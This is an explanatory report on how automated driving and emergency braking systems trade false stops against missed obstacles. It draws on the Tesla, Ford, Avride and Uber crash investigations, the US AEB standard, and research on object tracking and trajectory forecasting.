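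NHTSA upgraded the Daimler investigation to an engineering analysis in October 2025, more than two years after opening it, and Land Line reported that it was still active in late November 2026. Other makers have had similar trouble. NHTSA said in *Automakers say new automatic emergency braking standard will cause more false positives* (Boigon, 2024) that it had opened 12 investigations into AEB since 2014, seven of which were then still open, and had issued 28 recalls involving forward collision avoidance.

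### How certain a system should be before it brakes

Let *p* be the probability that there is a real obstacle ahead, given all the sensor data. Let *C*false be the harm from braking for nothing, and *C*miss the harm from failing to brake for a real obstacle. Braking does harm only if the road is clear, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*false. Not braking has an expected cost of *p* × *C*miss. Braking is therefore the better choice when

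(1 − *p*) × *C*false < *p* × *C*miss

Solving for *p* gives

*p* > *C*false ÷ (*C*false + *C*miss)

If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false stop, the system should brake whenever the probability of an obstacle is above 1%, even though there will usually be no obstacle.

A car with an attentive driver can wait for stronger evidence of a hazard before it brakes. Suppose a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false stop when nobody else can brake. The car should then brake once the probability of a hazard exceeds about 0.1%. If a driver would catch 99 out of every 100 misses, the expected harm of a miss falls to 10 times that of a false stop, and the threshold rises to about 9%. The maker of a driver-assistance system can therefore justify a much higher threshold than the maker of a robotaxi, but only if its drivers are watching the road.

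Tesla's 2016 figure for full braking, about 99.99% certainty of a collision, is very hard to reconcile with this rule. Taken literally, it implies that a false stop does about 10,000 times as much harm as a missed collision, which is implausible. Timing may explain some of the difference, because the rule compares braking now with not braking at all, whereas a car can also wait a tenth of a second for another radar snapshot, and the evidence usually improves as the car gets closer. Tesla accepted that braking this late might only reduce the speed of the impact, and the milder braking it planned at lower confidence would do less harm when mistaken. Even so, 99.99% was probably a loose way of saying that the car should almost never brake hard by mistake, not a calculated threshold.

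The probability *p* itself is usually low because harmless structures vastly outnumber real obstacles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cars pass 100,000 bridges, signs and gantries for every real obstacle in the lane. The system detects 99% of real obstacles and raises a false alarm at only 0.1% of the harmless structures. For each real obstacle, there are

100,000 × 0.001 = 100 false stops

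and 0.99 true ones. Only about 1% of the alarms are real. A driver who passes 20 structures a day would get a false stop about every 50 days, but would come across a real obstacle only once in 14 years. From the driver's seat, such a system would seem to be broken, even though it almost never misses anything.

Engineers could adjust the confidence threshold to reduce the false stops. The table compares three settings, again with invented numbers.

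| Setting | Real obstacles missed | False alarms at harmless structures | False stops per real obstacle | Share of stops that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 1% | 0.1% | 100 | 1% |
| Medium | 5% | 0.01% | 10 | 9% |
| Strict | 20% | 0.001% | 1 | 44% |

If a miss does as much harm as 1,000 false stops, the sensitive setting does as much harm per real obstacle as 100 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 110 false stops. The figure is 60 for the medium setting and 201 for the strict one, so the medium setting is best. It remains so as long as a miss is between 60 and 2,250 times as harmful as a false stop. Outside that range, another setting is best, even though the detector is the same.

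Better evidence can reduce both errors, which changing the threshold cannot do. If a list of known structures covered 99% of the 100,000, the car would have to classify only the remaining 1,000. The sensitive setting would then cause one false stop per real obstacle instead of 100, and it would miss no additional obstacles unless some were under listed bridges.

### The US standard for emergency braking

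US regulators have had to decide how to balance the two errors. In May 2024, under a mandate from Congress, NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which requires AEB on new cars and light trucks. In the final rule, an exhibit to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Petition for Review* (2025), NHTSA estimates that the standard will save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year.

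The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires AEB to work at speeds from 10 to 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead and from 10 to 73 km/h for a pedestrian. In track tests, the car must avoid any contact. For example, it must stop before reaching a stationary vehicle from any speed up to 80 km/h without help from the driver. In a test at speeds between 70 and 100 km/h, a robot or similar device presses the brake pedal, but not hard enough to prevent a collision on its own.

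There are two tests for false activation, both at 80 km/h in daylight. In one, the car drives over a harmless steel trench plate, the kind that road crews use to cover holes, measuring 2.4 by 3.7 metres and 25 millimetres thick. In the other, the car drives between two stationary test vehicles 4.5 metres apart. The car fails if its automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more to the deceleration that manual braking would produce.

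A drop of 15 mph in two seconds, in the middle of the range that Tesla owners described, would exceed that limit, since it is an average deceleration of about 0.34 g. The limit applies to any automatic braking, and the test conditions allow cruise control to be on, so braking by cruise control would probably count too.

But neither test involves a bridge, a sign or a shadow. The standard excludes overhead structures from every test and requires a uniform track with no dips and a slope of no more than 1%. A car could pass and still brake for a bridge over a dip, the case Tesla described in 2016. The exclusions are reasonable in a legal standard because they make the tests repeatable, but they leave much of the known problem untested. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety told Boigon that these tests were the best NHTSA could do for now, because it is hard to determine how new technology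 fails before it is on the road.

### The automakers' objection

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, argued that the standard would significantly increase false positives and cause new rear-end crashes. It said that at higher speeds the system must predict a collision and intervene earlier. Honda and Bosch worried that current sensors could not identify objects far enough away to guarantee no contact while keeping false positives down.

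A calculation supports part of this objection. At 0.8 g, a car needs about 8 metres to stop from 40 km/h and about 31 metres from 80 km/h, so it must begin braking 0.7 seconds before impact at the lower speed and 1.4 seconds before at the higher one. With 1.4 seconds left, a driver may still be planning to steer around the vehicle ahead. Braking at that point would feel like a false positive to the driver, even if the system had detected the vehicle correctly.

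The Alliance asked NHTSA to permit contact at up to 10 km/h, which would do little to reduce false positives. A car that brakes at 0.8 g and hits the target at 10 km/h started braking only half a metre too late, which is about 0.02 seconds at 80 km/h. The allowance would mainly help with variation between test runs. The Alliance pointed to NHTSA research in which the moment of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. Because of this variation, a maker that must pass every time has to set its system to brake earlier on average, and earlier braking tends to produce more false positives. The Alliance also asked for repeated attempts, such as five passes out of seven, which would have addressed the variation more directly.

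NHTSA rejected both requests in its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). It argued that the no-contact requirement was practicable and met the need for safety, and that the law let it set standards that force carmakers to improve their technology. One car it had tested, which cost less than the market average, was able to meet the requirements without being designed for them. The Alliance had already objected that even this car failed some runs of the hardest test. NHTSA also cited the rate of improvement. In tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety at 70 km/h, the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary target every time rose from 10% in the 2023 model year to 56% in 2024.

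Those figures show that carmakers can make AEB miss less often, but they don't cover false braking over the same year, so half of the objection remains unanswered. However, the rise in rear-end crashes that carmakers expect is only a prediction, and the Insurance Institute and the motoring group AAA both supported a strict standard.

### A delay that is still only a proposal

The Alliance went to court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since that February, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. The 2029 date stands until NHTSA adopts a final rule, although the title of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests that the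 extension has already happened.

NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected", whereas in 2024 the agency cited rapid progress as a reason to keep the standard strict. The evidence from the two periods doesn't quite conflict, because the 2024 figures came from tests at 70 km/h, while the agency's preliminary tests of 2025 models found problems at high speeds and in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a group that supports the standard, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous in a statement quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026).

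The standard, which has not yet taken effect, covers only vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, so it would not apply to the Freightliners under investigation. NHTSA and the federal trucking regulator proposed an AEB requirement for heavy trucks in 2023 and are now revising it after strong opposition. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes one incident behind that opposition, in which a false activation on a snowy Michigan highway made Carrie Moore's truck jackknife and nearly hit a median.

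NHTSA has asked the public and the industry for data on false-positive braking in cars and the risks of unexpected braking. It allowed 60 days for comments. Carmakers are most likely to have this data, since they can record when their systems brake and whether the driver overrides them by pressing the accelerator.

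## Stopped vehicles and barriers straight ahead

A car whose software ignores stationary radar echoes must rely on its cameras and its driver to notice a stopped vehicle or a barrier. In early 2018, two Teslas on Autopilot ran into stationary objects on Californian motorways in daylight. Both sped up in the last few seconds before impact because the cruise control no longer detected a vehicle to follow.

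### The barrier at Mountain View

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X was following another car south on US Highway 101 at about 65 mph, with its cruise control set to 75. Ahead, an exit lane split off to the left. A paved triangle called a gore, which vehicles are not supposed to enter, separated that lane from the Tesla's. The gore widened over 630 feet until it reached a concrete barrier. A crash attenuator, which collapses to absorb an impact, stood in front of the barrier.

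NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the last ten seconds before the crash from the Tesla's data. Autopilot began steering left towards the gore, the area between diverging lanes, 5.9 seconds before impact, when the Tesla was 560 feet from the crash cushion. Two seconds later it was in the middle of the gore, 375 feet away. The car it had been following stayed in the correct lane, so the cruise control no longer detected a vehicle ahead and accelerated from 61.9 mph. The Tesla hit the crash cushion at 70.8 mph, and the driver died. The Tesla gave no collision warning, and neither the software nor the driver braked.

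When the car began to accelerate, it was 375 feet (114 metres) from the barrier and still had room to stop. Stopping from 61.9 mph at 0.5 g takes 78 metres, which left 1.3 seconds to detect the barrier. The car sped up instead, which added about 31% to the energy of the impact.

Worn paint probably explains the steering. The line between the Tesla's lane and the gore had faded, while the line on the far side of the gore was clearer. If the software missed the faded line and used the clearer one, it would have steered left to centre the car in a lane that did not exist. Tesla's engineers similarly suggested that the system had probably lost its lane prediction for a moment, picked up the stronger line, or both. The NTSB could not confirm the exact reason.

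Investigators found the same error twice in 15 days of data from earlier commutes. Autopilot had steered left, apparently near the same gore, and both times the driver had his hands on the wheel and corrected it within two seconds. He texted a friend about the problem four days before the crash. People driving without Autopilot may have trouble with this junction too. A Toyota Prius had crushed the same attenuator 11 days before the Tesla crash, and nobody had replaced it. The NTSB concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have survived if the attenuator had been working.

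The car's failure to brake is a separate problem from its steering. Tesla had built its collision warning and AEB to detect vehicles. NHTSA's tests at the time used only vehicle-shaped targets and went up to 45 mph, and this model met their criteria. The NTSB therefore concluded that these systems were not designed to detect the attenuator, and that NHTSA did not require them to. It asked NHTSA to add roadside hardware to its consumer tests. The 2024 AEB standard still doesn't cover such hardware.

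In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB said that Autopilot steered into the gore "due to system limitations" and that the driver did not respond, probably because of a game on his phone. Its statements on the two Florida crashes did not cite an error by the automation. In June 2018, Tesla added an immediate alert for drivers whose hands are off the wheel when the software detects unusual lane lines. The NTSB did not know whether this would have prevented the crash.

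### The fire truck at Culver City

On 22 January, two months before the Mountain View crash, a 2014 Model S was following a large SUV or pickup at about 21 mph on Interstate 405. A fire truck with its emergency lights flashing was parked diagonally across the lane to protect the scene of an earlier crash. Three to four seconds before the Tesla reached the fire truck, the vehicle in front moved right to go around it, a manoeuvre engineers call a cut-out. According to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, the Tesla then accelerated towards its set speed of 80 mph and hit the truck at 31 mph, but nobody was hurt.

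The car covered about 35 metres in its last three seconds, and would have needed 9 metres to stop from 21 mph at 0.5 g. But it warned the driver only 0.49 seconds before impact, and automatic emergency braking never activated. Braking at 0.8 g from the moment of the warning could have cut the impact speed to roughly 20 mph.

A cut-out is hard for a system that discounts stationary echoes. When a vehicle ahead brakes to a stop, the radar has already registered it as moving, so the system can keep tracking it. The fire truck had not moved since it came into view, so in this respect its echo was like that of a sign or a bridge. As in the Florida crashes, AEB needed both sensors to agree, and Tesla told the NTSB that complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent classification. A fire truck at an angle might well be such a shape. This could explain why the system warned late and did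 not brake, but the camera's data were not available to confirm it.

Tesla's manual warned that cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle when the one in front moves out of the way, "especially" above 50 mph, but this car was traveling at less than half that speed. Other manufacturers' cars shared the limitation. Euro NCAP assessed ten models in 2018, and the NTSB notes that several performed inadequately when approaching a stationary vehicle, even when no car in front had moved out of the way first.

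### How long the hazards were visible

The Culver City crash was the earliest in a series that led NHTSA to open an investigation in August 2021. By June 2022, NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covered 16 crashes into emergency and road-maintenance vehicles. All 16 happened on controlled-access highways, the kind of road Tesla intended Autopilot for.

In most of these crashes the collision warning activated just before impact, and AEB intervened in about half, so the systems had usually detected something, but too late. In the crashes with video, an attentive driver could have seen the scene an average of eight seconds before impact, during which a car at 65 mph travels more than 230 metres.

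NHTSA later widened the investigation to 956 reported crashes. The closing report, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), excludes 489 for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, object or person in its path. Thirteen of these 211 crashes were fatal. The other 256 mostly involved cars that lost grip on wet roads or drivers who had switched off the automated steering without realising it.

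For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the results:

| Time visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

A driver at 65 mph who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 0.8 g needs about 97 metres to stop, a distance the car covers in 3.4 seconds at that speed. In more than half of these crashes, the hazard was visible for well over 3.4 seconds. Tesla's forward cameras sit behind the windscreen, so they probably had a similar view for a similar time. Most of these crashes therefore can't be explained by hazards that appeared too suddenly for a driver or the car to respond.

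The figures don't show which part of the software failed. NHTSA describes hazards beyond Autopilot's capabilities in "obstacle detection and/or forward path planning". This could mean that the perception system missed the hazards, or that it detected them and the car still did not brake. The figures also don't give a crash rate, because they leave out every stopped vehicle that Autopilot or its driver avoided.

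### The driver's share

Each of these crashes required two failures. The car did not respond to the hazard in time, and neither did the person supervising it. If the software fails to respond to a fraction *m* of stopped vehicles, and the driver then fails to step in for a fraction *d* of those,

share of stopped vehicles hit = *m* × *d*

Suppose the software fails to brake for one stopped vehicle in 1,000, and an attentive driver for one in 10,000. Together they would hit one in 10 million. But a driver who has watched the car stop correctly hundreds of times may well look away. If the driver's failure rate rises to one in five, the pair hits one in 5,000, twice as many as the attentive driver would alone. These numbers are invented, but they show how a fairly reliable system can make driving more dangerous if people rely on it. Each crash requires both the software and the driver to fail,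 and blaming one does not explain why the other failed.

Tesla says the driver is responsible. After the Culver City findings, it told Fortune (2019) that Autopilot repeatedly reminds drivers to stay attentive and stops working for those who ignore the warnings, and that its own data showed drivers were safer with Autopilot than without it. NHTSA has pointed out that such comparisons leave out many crashes, because Tesla's published rates typically count only those that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of crashes reported to the police involve an airbag.

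Tesla's argument has some merit. The Culver City driver told investigators that he knew the car did not fully drive itself, yet he was having coffee and a bagel on the way to work and never saw the fire truck. But Autopilot's reminders depended on slight turning forces on the steering wheel, which do not measure attention. Below 25 mph, the Culver City car would have allowed ten minutes without any such force before displaying a warning. Detailed data were available for 11 of the 16 emergency-scene crashes. In all 11, the car had detected hands on the wheel before impact, and no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds beforehand. These drivers were mostly meeting the monitoring system's requirements.

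NHTSA argued in 2022 that driver misuse does not rule out a defect, particularly if the design makes the misuse foreseeable. It had applied a different standard after the Williston crash, when it concluded that Tesla had addressed the unreasonable risks of inattention. The 2022 standard seems more sensible for a product that needs constant supervision, because its maker can predict that some drivers will stop supervising it.

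### A recall of the warnings

In December 2023, Tesla recalled just over two million cars, every US model it had built with Autopilot. According to Electrek (2024), Tesla made clear in the defect notice that it disagreed with NHTSA's findings. The remedy was a software update to how Autopilot supervised drivers. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes, including larger alerts, stricter checks just after a driver switches Autopilot on, and a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings. The recall addressed *d* but not *m*, since none of the five changes made the car better at detecting a stopped vehicle.

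NHTSA opened a query into the remedy four months later, after identifying 20 crashes, nine of them frontal, in cars that already had the update. In the agency's preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, the warnings began no sooner than before the recall. One change lets drivers start Autopilot with a single pull of the lever, to reduce confusion about which functions are on. It was optional on existing cars, and drivers could switch it off again, even while the car was moving. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do as little as it could.

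Nine frontal crashes in under five months is about two a month, compared with about five a month in the year to August 2023. The drop might mean the remedy helped a little, but the comparison is weak because the later count was preliminary and cars received the update at different times. Tesla had updated 98.8% of the cars by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion on whether the update worked.

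### Ford's hands-free system

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways, so it monitors where they are looking, which should measure attention better than steering force does. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles eight days apart, killing three people. The NTSB presented its findings on both crashes in March 2026.

In San Antonio, Texas, the Ford hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway at night. Jalopnik's *NTSB Recommends Ford BlueCruise Changes After Fatal Crash Investigation* reports that the Ford was going 74 mph and its driver was looking at the central display. In Philadelphia, the driver was intoxicated and using a phone when the Ford hit two stationary cars. In both crashes, neither the driver nor the Ford braked or steered just before impact, according to the NTSB summary in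 The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Blames Ford BlueCruise In Fatal Crashes, Asks For Federal Oversight*.

The NTSB found that the drivers had relied too much on the automation and that the monitoring missed glances away from the road, CNN (2026) reported. Ford says that BlueCruise isn't fully autonomous and that it checks whether drivers are paying attention, which is much the same defence as Tesla's. The NTSB asked for better driver monitoring and for federal performance standards for systems like this one. The standards matter because better monitoring would not make the car brake. The tests in the 2024 AEB standard don't cover a crash like San Antonio's either, because 74 mph (119 km/h) is above their top speed for a stationary vehicle.

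### Similar crashes with different causes

Different changes could have prevented these similar-looking crashes. Fresh paint or better lane prediction would probably have kept the Mountain View car out of the gore, but neither would have helped at Culver City, where the car was in the correct lane. A system that braked on weaker evidence could have stopped in time there, though it would also have made more false stops. That change might not have saved the Mountain View driver, because Tesla had built its braking to respond to vehicles, and lowering a detector's confidence threshold doesn't add barriers to the types of objects it can detect.

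The BlueCruise crashes had the same outcome as the Culver City crash, but the lack of braking doesn't prove that they had the same cause. The sensors could have missed the stopped cars, or the software could have detected them and dismissed them as harmless. Better sensors or training data would address the first problem, but the second requires a different tradeoff between missing hazards and braking for harmless objects.

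In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes in Austin and Dallas involving cars from Avride, a robotaxi company that works with Uber, as Jones reports in *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes*. The cars were driving themselves with safety monitors on board. NHTSA cited improper lane changes, poor responses to other vehicles and collisions with stationary objects, including a dumpster. One car hit the door of a parked truck, causing a minor injury. Another merged into a van while avoiding a truck.

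A robotaxi in a city can't stop for every stationary object near its path or ignore them all, so it has to judge how far each one sticks out. Suppose a car 2.1 metres wide with its mirrors passes a dumpster that leaves 2.3 metres of a lane free. If the car aims for the middle of the gap, it has 10 centimetres on each side. A perception system that places the dumpster's edge 25 centimetres too far from the lane could detect the dumpster and classify it correctly, and the car would still hit it. The car that merged into a van had apparently responded to the truck, so its error was probably in detecting the van, predicting its movement or choosing the path.

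NHTSA has not established what caused the Avride crashes, and in some of them other drivers turned into the robotaxis. But the monitors, whose job was to watch the road, were not much more effective as a backup than the drivers of the Teslas and Fords. Only one crash report mentions a monitor trying to intervene. When the clearance is a few centimetres, a monitor may not be able to tell that the car has misjudged the gap until the car touches something.

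## The Tempe pedestrian whose label kept changing

In many of the Tesla and Ford crashes, investigators could not tell whether the software had missed the obstacle or had detected it and kept driving. The evidence is much better for a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Uber gave investigators a log of how its software had classified her and where it had predicted she would go. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, early enough to stop, but its software did not recognise an imminent collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

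### What the car recorded

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with a lidar, eight radars, eleven cameras and its own automated driving system. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The car was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand through lane of North Mill Avenue, and Herzberg was walking towards that lane from the median on the left. The table shows the log from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

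| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | In the car's path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | No |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary | No |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | No |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | No |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Along the left lane and stationary, alternating | No |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | No |
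| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | No |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary | Partly |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Fully |

Herzberg was about 350 feet (107 metres) away when the system first detected her. The system would pass a test that checked only whether it detected her. But the car never braked for her. It slowed to 39 mph before impact because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

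The software's prediction 1.5 seconds before impact was especially bad because it treated Herzberg as standing still when she was already partly in the car's lane. It planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards, and within 0.3 seconds she had moved too far for that to work.

The NTSB did not establish why the label kept changing. A person walking beside a bicycle has a shape partly like a pedestrian's and partly like a cyclist's, and such examples may well have been rare in the training data. The detector's scores for the different classes could therefore have been close together. If so, a small change in the lidar points would be enough to change which class scored highest.

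### How a change of label erased the forecast

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a goal that depended on its label. For example, it usually assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It gave no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, when an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

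A rough reconstruction shows how much information this threw away. When the radar first detected Herzberg, she was 3.0 metres from the kerb of the median. At 3.9 seconds before impact, she had just entered the left through lane, which began about 6.0 metres from the kerb, judging by the road and lane widths in the NTSB report. Her crossing speed was therefore about

(6.0 − 3.0) ÷ (5.6 − 3.9) = 1.76 metres per second

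which is a brisk walk. The car's lane began 4.2 metres further on, so at this speed she would reach it 2.4 seconds later, or 1.5 seconds before impact. That is exactly when the log first places her partly in the car's path. If she kept going, she would be 12.9 metres from the kerb when the car arrived, about 0.6 metres to the right of the middle of its lane and directly in front of it. A straight line through two positions would have predicted the crash almost four seconds ahead.

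After a change of label, the software had only one position to work with, and one position gives no speed. If she had stood still at 6.0 metres, the car would have passed her safely. A second position does not help much if it comes too soon. Suppose the lidar measures her position every tenth of a second, with a typical error of 10 centimetres each time. The difference between two measurements has a typical error of 14 centimetres, so the estimated speed could easily be wrong by

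0.14 ÷ 0.1 = 1.4 metres per second

This is nearly as large as her actual speed. Over 1.7 seconds, the same errors would put the estimate off by only 0.08 metres per second. With so little history after each change, the forecast probably depended mostly on the goal assigned to the new class, and crossing the road was not a goal assigned to vehicles or bicycles.

The car could have stopped with room to spare if it had kept her tracking history. Uber limited its automated braking to 7 m/s² (0.71 g) and let the deceleration increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Stopping from 20 metres per second within those limits takes about 42 metres. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away, so it could have started braking as late as 2.3 seconds before impact. In its last forecast before that deadline, the car predicted that she would travel along the left lane.

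### Where Uber expected people to cross

Uber's designers had also assumed that pedestrians away from crosswalks would not be trying to cross the road, so the software did not assign them that goal. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the system could not classify an object as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk. This seems to be an understandable mistake, because one passage of the NTSB report attributes the missing label to the lack of a crosswalk. Elsewhere, the NTSB explains that the system could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but did not predict that they would cross.

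Even without a goal for a person, the software could use their measured speed to predict that they would cross, as long as it kept labelling them a pedestrian. So the missing goal might not have been fatal if the label had been correct and stable. The changing labels would also have done less harm if the software had kept the pedestrian's earlier positions.

The assumption about crosswalks roughly matched Arizona law. Between adjacent junctions with traffic signals, pedestrians must use a marked crosswalk, and elsewhere they must give way to vehicles if they cross outside one. But the assumption did not match how people behave. The median had a brick pattern that looked like a path, alongside signs telling people not to cross, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Their operators said they routinely met people crossing between junctions,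 and Uber trained them for it but had not designed its software to expect jaywalkers.

More training data might have made the label steadier, but it would not have changed this assumption or the rule that discarded past positions. Both were choices about how to use the detector's output, and an engineer could have found them by reading the design, before a rare scene exposed them.

### One second without braking

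When the software finally recognised the emergency, the car still did not brake. If avoiding a collision required more braking than Uber's limits allowed, the system began what the company called action suppression. For one second, or until the operator took over, it held back braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not warn the operator that this had begun.

Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. A short wait can filter out most false alarms. If 60% of them lasted from each tenth of a second to the next, about six in 1,000 (0.6¹⁰) would remain after one second, whereas a real pedestrian would still be there. Uber also had reason to worry about being hit from behind. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in self-driving mode since September 2016, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back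 of the Uber car. The NTSB did not report how many of those 25 followed unnecessary braking.

The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the one-second wait began, and it travelled nearly 19 metres before the wait ended. The software then applied a second rule, which allowed hard braking only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise the car would sound an alarm and slow down gently. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact. Under these rules, the later the software recognised a hazard, the less likely the car was to brake hard for it.

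Removing the wait alone would have changed little. Even if Uber had also let the car brake when braking could only soften an impact, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39, because of the limit on how quickly braking could build up. With the looser limit Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at roughly 24 mph, which is much more survivable.

Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the trip looking down. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond in time. It gave her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. According to *What's my role?* (Ryan et al.,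 2024), prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with the family out of court.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own AEB, because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes had no mechanism for selecting between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its AEB on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Slowing down was enough to avoid her, because it gave her time to walk clear.

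Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so these results are optimistic. However, in a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research, a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it. In Volvo's simulation, the car warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and AEB activated at 1.4 seconds, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software detected the emergency. Uber's software then suppressed braking for another second, and its alarm came more than two seconds later than Volvo's warning.

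### What Uber changed

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Its software now kept an object's previous positions when the label changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed action suppression, allowed emergency braking even when it could only make a crash less severe, and let the deceleration build up four times as quickly. It also left Volvo's AEB on and put a second employee back in the car.

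Uber then replayed the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The company reported that the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her path and began braking more than four seconds before impact. This is encouraging, but the new version included other changes too, so the replay does not show which change would have saved her. Uber's engineers also knew what had happened in the crash, so the replay is a weak test of how the software would handle a different scene.

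Uber said that removing action suppression had not increased false alarms. That may have depended on the lower speed. At 25 mph a car can stop in less than a third of the distance it needs at 45 mph, so the software can wait for better evidence before it has to brake.

### Keeping the motion when the label is uncertain

Three months before the crash, *Track, then Decide* (2017) had already described a system that used stereo cameras to track objects without first classifying them. This was difficult because the system had to follow a lot of candidate objects, many of which would turn out to be of no interest.

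Linking detections from frame to frame by their motion is still the usual approach in 3D tracking, according to *CLIFT* (2026). Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of an object's position and velocity. It predicts where the object should be in the next frame and then corrects the prediction:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction)

The weight *K* is between 0 and 1 in this simple form, and is larger when the measurement is more reliable than the prediction. The filter corrects the velocity in a similar way, so each new measurement refines the tracker's existing estimate. The calculation doesn't require the object's class.

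Class can still affect the result. *CANMOT* (2026) proposes different noise settings for each class, because pedestrians and cars move differently and sensors measure them with different accuracy. A wrong label would then give some measurements too much or too little weight, but it wouldn't necessarily reset the velocity. The problem is more serious if a tracker links only detections with the same label, because a change from "vehicle" to "bicycle" would then start a new track with no history, much as it did at Tempe.

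One way around this is to choose the label from the whole track. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) describes a roadside system that kept following objects while their labels changed. In a small test, the most common label was correct for 47 of 48 tracks. The exception was a cyclist riding straight towards the lidar, whom the system labelled a pedestrian. A majority vote would not have given Herzberg the right label, because Uber's system never called her a pedestrian, but keeping the track would have helped her more than correcting the label.

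Trackers can also preserve an object's motion when the detector misses it. The method in *Radar-Informed 3D Multi-Object Tracking under Adverse Conditions* (2026) looks for radar points at the object's predicted position and updates the track if it finds enough. Other designs carry a learned description of each object from one frame to the next. *Bridging Perspectives* (2025) describes one in which an object keeps its identity only while the detector remains confident about it, so an object that is hard to recognise could still lose its history.

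Changing labels also cause problems in forecasting. Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* that most forecasting methods used only the most likely class, even when the detector supplied a probability for each one. If an object's probabilities go from 51% vehicle and 49% bicycle to the reverse, such a method treats it as a different kind of object. Their model, HAICU, uses all the probabilities, so its forecast should change only slightly.

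*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compares HAICU with a nearly identical model that ignores class probabilities. Both keep an object's motion history. Each model made five forecasts, and the researchers measured the average error of the best one. Over three seconds, it was 0.63 metres for HAICU and 0.72 metres for the other model. Assuming that everything continues at its current velocity gave an error of 1.29 metres. Over eight seconds, that assumption did about as well as either model. Class probabilities seem to help, but only modestly when a model already has the motion history.

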